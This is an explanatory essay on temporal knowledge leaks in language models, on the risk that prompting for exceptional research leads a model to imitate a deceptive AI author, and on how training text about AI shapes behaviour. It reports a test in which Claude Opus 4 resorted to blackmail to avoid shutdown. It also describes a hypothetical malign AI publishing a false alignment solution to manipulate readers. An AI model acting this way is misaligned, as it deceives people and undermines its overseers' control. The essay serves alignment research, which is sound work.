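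A model can answer the factual questions correctly while still using what it knows about later events. For example, it can recall that India blocked TikTok in 2020, notice that this comes after the cutoff, and answer "yes". To do this, it must know both the later fact and its date.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) set a model's knowledge cutoff to December 2020 in the prompt and asked whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. The model wrote that the country's legislature had voted for this on 9 June 2021. It then added that it had no information about events after its cutoff and answered "no", which the test counts as a success.

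An indirect question is harder because the model has to identify that the familiar answer depends on a later event. For the Olympics, it has to connect 2021 with the pandemic, retrieve the date the pandemic began, and infer what would have happened without it. This may be why the reasoning models did so much better on the counterfactual questions.

However, asking an ordinary model to reason can make it do worse. Asai and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" lowered GPT-4o's success on the counterfactual questions from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the reasoning brings up later facts, which influence the answer. Their rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones because they kept only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff.

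Models were better at answering from an earlier date when they wrote one sentence restating their cutoff and another giving relevant facts with their dates. These sentences raised GPT-4o's success rate to 66.4% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 39.0% to 58.6%. They probably act as extra evidence for the earlier date.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event, so the correct answer was always "no". Llama answered correctly 72.0% of the time with the basic cutoff prompt and 89.5% of the time when the two sentences were added.

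### Leaked outcomes in forecasting

A forecast is a harder test, because the model has to be as uncertain as a well-informed person would have been at the time. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 were resolved before any model's training data ended. The other 276 or so were still open when the last model's data ended, so no model could have learned the outcomes.

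The prompt instructed the models to use no information from after 1 January 2023, a date before the outcome of any question. Li and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the models' performance on the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy coverage makes the outcomes of events such as elections harder to suppress.

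The evidence suggests that the later questions were about as hard as the earlier ones. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, counting only predictions from the first two weeks of each question. On questions from the last three months of 2024, GPT-5.1, whose training data ended that September, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data ran a few months longer, scored 0.136. On questions that were new to both models, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

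Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to detect this problem. With the cutoff instruction, over 98% of the written reasoning contained no explicit reference to later events, yet the gap remained. It was larger for the three models trained by reinforcement learning to reason (0.097) than for the other six (0.067). Li and colleagues think this training rewards both correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow instructions, so a model learns to justify an outcome it already has. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and three models are a small sample.

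Occasionally the leak is obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, because Turkey and Hungary had "already ratified" the application.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, looked for leaks in economic forecasts without comparing different questions. They gave three open models the same US figures for interest rates, growth and inflation, but changed the date given as "today". In one pair of prompts, the date was either 15 May 2005 or 15 February 2030, and both prompts prohibited using any knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except the figures provided. A model that followed this instruction should make the same forecasts from both prompts, because it has the same information.

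Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts from each prompt, and none of the models passed. A date could affect a forecast for reasons other than leaked knowledge, such as how a model responds to particular numbers. To check this, they moved the cutoff close to the models' release and varied only the future date. In most cases the forecasts then differed less, which makes leaked knowledge the more likely explanation.

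*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured recall more directly. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B what had happened to a company at a given date without giving it any news from the time. The model's training data ended in December 2023, and its recall fell sharply for dates in the following year. For forecasts about that later period, the recall measure no longer had a detectable effect on how well the model appeared to predict outcomes.

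### Models trained only on older text

Developers can rule out most leaks by training a model only on text from before the chosen date. Yan, Tang and colleagues (*DatedGPT*, 2026) trained twelve small models this way, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The researchers sorted the pages by the date a web crawler collected them, so a page could be older than its assigned year but not newer.

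Post-training could have introduced later knowledge, because present-day people and models write the usual instruction data. Yan and colleagues instead had a current model turn each year's documents into questions and answers. They kept only pairs whose words all came from the source document or from a list of function words, such as conjunctions and pronouns. The models seem to be limited to their period. For example, the 2020 model's prediction error on company news began to rise steadily around the date its training data ends.

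The series can also be used to measure how much later knowledge inflates the results of a financial test. The models rated 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When each year's headlines were rated by the previous year's model, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. Using the 2024 model for every year raised this to 0.330. Yan and colleagues attribute the increase to later knowledge and consider better training data an unlikely cause. However, the 2024 model scored slightly higher on general tests than the 2013 model (41.8 and 39.4 on average), so greater ability could explain a little of the increase.

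These models are far less capable than the chat assistants in the prompting experiments. On MMLU, the 2013 model scored 23.1% and the 2024 model 23.7%, no better than guessing. The low scores are probably due to the models' small size and short training, since SmolLM, a slightly larger model without a date limit, scored only 27.1%. A date limit doesn't in itself make a model weak, but developers have to train a new model for each date, which would be very expensive at the size of a leading assistant.

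A model may also invent an answer when it lacks the relevant information. The 2024 model did this when asked about Claude Code, a programming tool released in February 2025. A historian who used such a model would still have to separate what people of the period believed from what the model had made up.

Models of earlier periods also have less text to learn from. Wilkens describes a 2026 model by Levine and colleagues with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. It is the largest historical language model so far, but its corpus is less than a twentieth the size of the general text used for Olmo 3. Wilkens also takes the project as evidence that later material is hard to keep out of the training text. Nobody has yet fully evaluated such models, partly because no living person can describe everyday life before about 1930 from memory.

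Prompting a modern model takes far fewer resources, but it doesn't reliably reproduce a period's prose either. Wilkens reports that Underwood and colleagues gave a contemporary model passages of period prose, but its output still wasn't consistent with the period. Further training on period text produced imitations that fooled simple automatic judges but not human experts. GPT-4o's imitations of Hemingway and Shelley kept much of its usual style, even when the prompt included a long passage.

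### Dates in the future

A corpus may contain real text from a past date, but it can't contain any from a future one. Suppose 20,000 documents in the corpus begin with a date in 1920. Half were written that year, and the rest are historical novels or other later works. After a 1920 date, the probability of real text from that year is 50%, and authentic period details in the prompt can raise it. If 1,000 documents begin with a date in 2040, all of them are fiction, forecasts or mistakes. Adding details to the prompt can't make real text from 2040 more likely if the model only matches frequencies in the corpus.

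A model might instead learn how the world changes and extrapolate. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) considered this possibility because they hoped to get better research from a model than anyone had yet written. They pointed out that training text comes from many dates, so a model might treat later text as a plausible addition to the corpus. But their best guess was that models at the time mostly didn't predict the future, and produced what someone in the present would write while claiming to be from the future.

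Their evidence was informal and came from models that are now very old. They gave text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether they were authentic. It often accepted an article with an earlier date but rejected the same article when the date was changed to one after 2022, even when nothing else in the text indicated the year.

The pattern was erratic, though. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York dated July, and reports of midterm elections in years that had none. Hubinger and colleagues believed only weakly that such models treated text about the future as fiction, and called for more research. Asking a model whether a text is authentic is also an indirect test of what it would write if given a future date.

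Some newer evidence comes from the fake-date experiment, where moving the supposed date as far as 2035 usually changed the economic forecasts only modestly when the cutoff was near the models' release. We would expect this if the models treated a future date as the present with a different label. But the prompts supplied the economic figures and prohibited the use of later knowledge, so the models had little reason to imagine how the world might have changed. The experiment also didn't test whether the models considered future-dated text authentic.

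Hubinger and colleagues suggested two ways to train models that might predict the future better. Developers could present the training text in chronological order, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text. They could also label every document with its date and web address, and users could then give their prompt a label with a future date. Asai and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dhingra and colleagues in which models trained on dated text learned to associate facts with particular times.

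A label with a future date would be as new to the model as the invented web addresses in the MeCo experiments, but those addresses contained familiar words. With a future date, the model could only extrapolate from the trend in earlier years.

Models trained on older text could provide a better test, because their output can be compared with real text written after their training data ends. Researchers could train a model on dated documents up to 2015, prompt it with a 2018 date, and compare the output with real news from both years. If the output resembled 2015 news with a few futuristic details, the model would only be presenting 2015 news as news from 2018.

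## Asking for a document better than any yet written

The earlier prompts pointed to existing text, such as Wikipedia's articles, Hemingway's novels or a past year's news. To get research that nobody has written yet, Hubinger and colleagues proposed describing the people who might write it, or the circumstances in which they would, and letting a model predict what they would write.

Their main example is research on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an earlier essay that credits the idea to janus, explains why a predictor seemed a fairly safe tool for this research. A predictor favours likely continuations over effective ones. If a prompt calls for a great many paperclips, the likely continuation is that somebody buys them from a shop, whereas a system built to maximise the number of paperclips might do something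 far more drastic.

The proposal also depends on prediction going beyond the training text. A model that only copied the researchers in that text would not be expected to do better than they did, but a model that predicts what researchers would write might, if the prompt implied that they had more skill or more time. Hubinger and colleagues still accept a limit, because predicting people can't produce work beyond what any conceivable group of people could do.

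### Observation conditionals

A prompt can specify what text appeared, but not what is true or who really wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a prompt an *observation conditional*. They compare the procedure that collected the training text to a camera, and the model predicts what the camera will show. If a camera in a vault shows a diamond, the diamond may be there, or a thief may have taken it and put a screen showing its image in front of the lens.

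They contrast two ways of asking for a newspaper article. Ideally, a user could condition the model on an article observed at nytimes.com. With an ordinary prompt, the user can only write "New York Times" above the text, and anyone who posts a copy, a parody or a writing exercise can do the same. A web address attached to every training document would be much better evidence of the source, as the experiments with labels suggest. But it wouldn't prove the source, because someone could have faked the address or put it on the wrong page.

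Hubinger and colleagues tried the idea on research by giving text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that there was no single solution, then listed general steps such as defining the system's goals. This is a reasonable prediction, since a real article with that title probably wouldn't contain a solution either.

They then put "ARC Technical Report:" before the title. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a specialist research group. This time the model wrote an introduction that described the report as a full solution, with "a set of principles and strategies" to follow. The added words apparently made an attempt at the problem more likely than an essay about its difficulty.

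Nobody knows how good that attempt was. The published sample is an introduction that announces a solution without giving one, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether it was the model's best effort. Suppose one in 10,000 documents announcing a full solution contains one. A prompt can guarantee the announcement without raising the chance of a real solution above one in 10,000.

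The evidence is also just one pair of outputs, though each was the first the researchers tried. They had earlier used a similar example with a future date, but withdrew it after further tests left them unsure the effect was real. The original base model mostly repeated itself or recited memorised text. text-davinci-003 had been through post-training, so it may have treated the longer title simply as a request for a more confident report.

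### Parodies, prompts and the model's own words

The document that best fits an extraordinary description may be a joke. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could describe either a serious book or an April Fools' post. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations that would rarely accompany a joke. For instance, the prompt could show the book still online on several days other than 1 April, technical discussions of it on other sites, reports from reliable newspapers, and cryptographically signed statements by researchers who had checked it.

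If parodies are 50 times as common as real textbooks, and each of three such observations is 10 times as likely in a real textbook as in a parody, the odds become 1,000 to 50 in favour of the real textbook, or about 95%. This again assumes that each observation adds separate evidence. Hubinger and colleagues expect the problem to be manageable because evidence can accumulate in this way.

Another innocent explanation for a very unlikely description is that somebody wrote it as a prompt. Training text contains plenty of prompts, because people post them online. A good prediction might then be a longer prompt, or the next entry in a collection of prompts. Hubinger and colleagues considered using a second model to screen out any prompt that it could distinguish from a real document. They doubted that this would work against a capable predictor, because some features of the world are much easier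 to check than to fake. For example, nobody has published the factors of the huge number RSA-2048. A document from a future in which someone had found the factors might include them, and anyone could check them by multiplying. A person writing a prompt today can't supply them. The researchers put more hope in models learning to continue a prompt as if its text had really appeared in the corpus.

The model's own writing can cause a similar problem. If the model is better at recognising its own style than at imitating a person's, then the longer its answer gets, the more evidence the text contains that the model wrote it. Almost any continuation is then a good prediction, because the model is predicting whatever it will write next.

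Hubinger and colleagues regarded two failures, a model extending its users' prompts and a model predicting only itself, as ordinary engineering problems. Either one makes a product useless, so developers have a commercial reason to fix it. Post-training seems to have largely stopped models from extending prompts.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a model predicting that another AI system was the author. When they gave text-davinci-002 the title "The future of AI", it produced a bland article about jobs and misuse, ending with a statement that an AI writer had written it. When they instead put "This article was written by" at the beginning, the model filled in "Sophia". Something about the finished article, or about a credit line at the end, had apparently made an AI author more likely. The model's post-training may also have biased it toward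 describing itself as an AI.

Demanding high quality can strengthen the effect. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was most likely played by exceptional people, but by 2022, a strong enough game had almost certainly been played by a computer.

Suppose AI wrote 10% of the documents in a corpus, and 1 in 1,000 AI documents is exceptional, compared with 1 in 100,000 human ones. In a million documents, AI wrote 100,000, of which 100 are exceptional, and people wrote 900,000, of which 9 are. AI therefore wrote 92% of the exceptional documents. A model trained on this corpus would write as a person nine times out of ten if asked only for a document, but usually as an AI if asked for an exceptional one.

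### How much of the web AI has written

The 10% in this calculation now has a real-world basis. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran automatic detectors on more than 5 million pages collected between 2019 and August 2026 from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the training text for language models. They used pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare, to measure how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing, and labelled test sets to measure how often the detectors missed AI writing.

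After correcting for both kinds of error, Visokay and colleagues estimated that AI had generated or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the two years before that.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found clear signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English pages alone, over three times the 10% figure, although both teams used the same archive and shared a detector.

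Missed pages explain only part of this gap. In outside tests, the detector the teams shared caught about 73% of fully AI-generated English text, so correcting for the rest would raise 10% to about 14%. The teams probably also used different cut-offs. Bestvater and colleagues flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, while Visokay and colleagues' settings flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, nearly all of which people must have written. A stricter cut-off wrongly flags less human writing but misses more lightly edited text. Estimates from a tenth to a third of English pages are therefore defensible, depending on how much editing counts.

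The share also varies across the web. Visokay and colleagues estimated it at 29.5% for .com pages, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. It was 27.5% on the least-linked sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6% on the most-linked. Neither team could see much of the web behind logins or paywalls. The Pew Research Center, where Bestvater works, notes that such sites are probably underrepresented in the archive.

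AI-written sites may be more common in search results than on the web as a whole. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) classified 4.3% of randomly chosen sites as mostly AI-written, but about 10% of the sites Bing returned for a set of how-to questions.

For a prompt that asks for research, scientific papers matter more than the web as a whole. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) concludes that around 10% of papers published in 2024 show signs of a language model's involvement. That matches the figure in the calculation, but a model can be involved in a paper without being its author. In a survey from early 2024, 9% of researchers said they often used such tools to restyle, summarise or draft text. If a person made the discovery and a model tidied the sentences, the paper is still evidence of what people can do.

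The calculation's other assumption is that AI documents are 100 times as likely to be exceptional. Evidence from the web and the journals doesn't settle whether that is true, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

| Share of documents by AI | AI a tenth as likely to be exceptional | Equally likely | 10 times as likely | 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
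| 6.1% (.edu pages) | 1% | 6% | 39% | 87% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 24% (all pages) | 3% | 24% | 76% | 97% |

(Each cell gives the probability that AI wrote an exceptional document.)

The second or third column may best describe the present web. AI text is most common on the pages that other sites link to least, and those pages are unlikely to contain outstanding research. A model trained on this web could reasonably treat excellence as evidence of a human author. As AI systems improve, later corpora will move toward the right-hand columns, as happened with chess.

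In the table, moving from an unlabelled page to an .edu address cuts the odds of an AI author roughly fivefold. But if AI is 100 times as likely to produce exceptional work, the probability of an AI author only falls from 97% to 87%.

The wording of a prompt could have the opposite effect. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023 on pages published after ChatGPT's release, and that words chatbots favour, such as "delve", had also spread. A user who has a chatbot polish a prompt may add these cues, and so make the model more likely to imitate an AI author. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

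### Why the predicted AI might be malign

An AI author would matter less if its work were good, but Hubinger and colleagues feared that a model might predict a malign AI that publishes a false alignment solution to manipulate its readers. A full solution to alignment within a year is very unlikely by ordinary means. When a prompt includes the claim that one has appeared, the model's prediction depends on the relative likelihood of improbable explanations, including a deceptive AI.

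The argument doesn't require any such AI to exist or to have written anything in the corpus. The model only has to assign it some probability, which rises with each observation that people are unlikely to have produced. The model doesn't need to be especially capable either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries hard to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that researcher's work, even though the researcher is only human.

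The comparison shows that the output would be untrustworthy, but it shows little about how much damage the output could do. A weak model can only manipulate readers in ways it can devise, and a careful reader might notice. Demanding machine-checkable proofs would help more, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that people don't know how to verify most of the useful work that way.

Another, much more ordinary explanation for a document that claims to solve a hard problem is that its author is wrong. Mistaken solutions to famous problems are common, and a prompt that gives only a title fits them very well. The malign AI becomes a serious alternative explanation only once the prompt contains enough evidence to rule out error, such as endorsements from many experts. Hubinger and colleagues recommend this kind of evidence for ruling out parody, but an AI able to fool or imitate the experts would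 produce it just as reliably as a real solution would.

### The proposed remedies

Hubinger and colleagues suggested labeling training text with its source and date for predicting the future. The same labels are also the simplest remedy here, because a prompt could then specify a reliable site or a date before AI wrote much. The researchers stress that developers should never train on false labels, because a model trained on some will assign some probability to the prompt's label being false too.

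A prompt can also describe a world in which advanced AI is less likely. It might report that a natural disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or that interest in AI has collapsed. The most extreme suggestion is a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to continue working for decades. (None of this has to be desirable, only plausible enough for the model to continue the text as if it were real.)

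This remedy has a limit, because a superintelligent AI might already exist in secret and be able to fake any observation in the prompt. Suppose the model assigns this a probability of 1 in a million. If the probability that people would produce the requested document is 1 in 1,000, they are 1,000 times more likely than the hidden AI to be its source. If that probability is 1 in 100 million, the hidden AI is 100 times more likely. Adding a nuclear war to the prompt makes the description less probable, so it can bring the prompt closer to the point where the hidden AI is the more likely source.

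To keep each request plausible, a user could divide the research into small pieces and run a separate prompt for each. But the user can't build later prompts on the model's earlier answers, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight would itself suggest an AI author. Running many prompts also raises the risk of a bad result. If each prompt has an independent 1% chance of leading the model to predict a deceptive AI, the chance of this happening at least once in 100 prompts is about 63%.

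Developers could also remove AI-written text from the corpus, hoping that the model would never predict an AI author. The filter would have to be nearly perfect, because any AI text that remains makes the model more likely to predict one. That would be difficult with current detectors. Visokay and colleagues' main detector caught only 36% of AI text in a test set of languages other than English. Training only on older text avoids the problem but leaves out everything written since.

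The most practical advice is to ask for work no better than the model can produce. To find that limit, Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing a series of prompts that describe increasingly impressive work, measuring the quality of the answers, and stopping when it no longer improves. Beyond that limit, a more ambitious prompt makes the model more likely to imitate an AI author without improving the answers. They acknowledge that, by this standard, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" was a poor prompt for a 2022 model.

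### Does text about AI change how a model behaves?

When Hubinger and colleagues published the malign-AI argument in 2023, they assumed that a model's picture of AI systems comes from its training text and affects what it writes. They had only anecdotes to support this assumption. Tice, Radmard and colleagues have since tested it directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

Researchers compared four base models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens, that differed mainly in what their training text said about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the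 other's.

The models then answered thousands of two-choice questions about what an AI assistant would do. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions. The table shows the share of harmful choices.

| Training text about AI | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
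|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents, AI chooses badly | 51% | 40% |
| With added documents, AI chooses well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on situations they didn't cover. The evidence that stories of bad AI do harm is weaker. Guessing gives 50%, so a rise from 45% to 51% might only mean that the model had become worse at telling the options apart. The bad examples also had no effect on situations they didn't cover. Better evidence is that the model improved when the researchers removed ordinary discussion of AI, although that filter removed much more than stories of bad AI, including technical writing on safety.

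The models all had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time in the covered situations, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, a model trained on text that portrays AI as malign won't necessarily become a malign assistant.

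Each result comes from a single training run, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting. The post-training also left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning that leading developers now use. Tice and colleagues tested what models expect an AI to do, which is only a step toward the original worry. They didn't test whether a request for outstanding research leads a model to write as an AI author would.

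Anthropic has made a similar claim about its own, much larger models. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that the company now attributes this mainly to internet text that shows AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very like the test reduced blackmail but didn't improve behaviour on a separate assessment. Training on stories about admirable AI characters and documents about the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude improved behaviour even on tests that looked nothing like the training text. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* quotes the researchers' explanation that stories can show a character's reasons as well as its actions.

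A remedy that works doesn't establish the cause, though. Good stories could improve a model whose bad behaviour came from somewhere else, such as rewards in post-training. The news site Silicon Canals made this objection after correcting its own article, which had presented the researchers' preferred hypothesis, science fiction, as the proven cause. It also pointed out that later models may have been trained on descriptions of the blackmail test, so a perfect score doesn't show how they would behave in another setting.

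*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes another experiment at Anthropic, in which a model had become more broadly misaligned after learning to cheat for rewards. Documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad character eliminated the broader misalignment. The paper also reports Hubinger's more recent worry that the problem could get much worse once models class themselves as superhuman AIs, because the corpus seems to portray those far more negatively than it portrays ordinary assistants. This is close to his original argument, except that the model is now predicting its own behaviour.

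### Whether an assistant still predicts the corpus

Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether this reasoning carries over from base models to models trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback, in which people's judgements of the answers determine the reward. The optimistic possibility, which they call the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, is that this training has the same effect as a prompt, and the trained model still predicts the corpus under some added condition.

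A mathematical result by Korbak and colleagues supports this. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the base model's probabilities. With that penalty, the ideal result of training is:

new probability of a text ∝ base model's probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward in the place of evidence. If β is 1 and one answer earns 3 points more than another, training multiplies the odds between them by e³, or about 20, the same as the formal opening did in the two-source example. With a weaker penalty, the reward counts for more, and the base model's probabilities for less.

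Real training only approximates this ideal. For example, post-trained models often lose variety even among answers that would earn equal rewards, which the formula doesn't predict. Even if the hypothesis holds, we may not be able to tell from the reward which condition the training has added. A reward for helpfulness fits "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well.

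Current assistants differ more from their base models than the assistants of 2023 did, because developers now use much more reinforcement learning. This weakens the original argument. A prompt for outstanding research may be less likely to make the model imitate a malign author from its training text, but describing outstanding researchers in the prompt may also improve the answer less.

Hubinger and colleagues considered it highly unsafe to have a predictor play an AI system, and wanted it to predict people instead. Under the persona selection model, chat products do have the predictor play an AI system, because the Assistant is the author of every ordinary reply. When someone types "ARC Technical Report" into a present-day assistant, the most likely author is therefore the Assistant writing in the format of a technical report, rather than a researcher at ARC or a hidden superintelligence.
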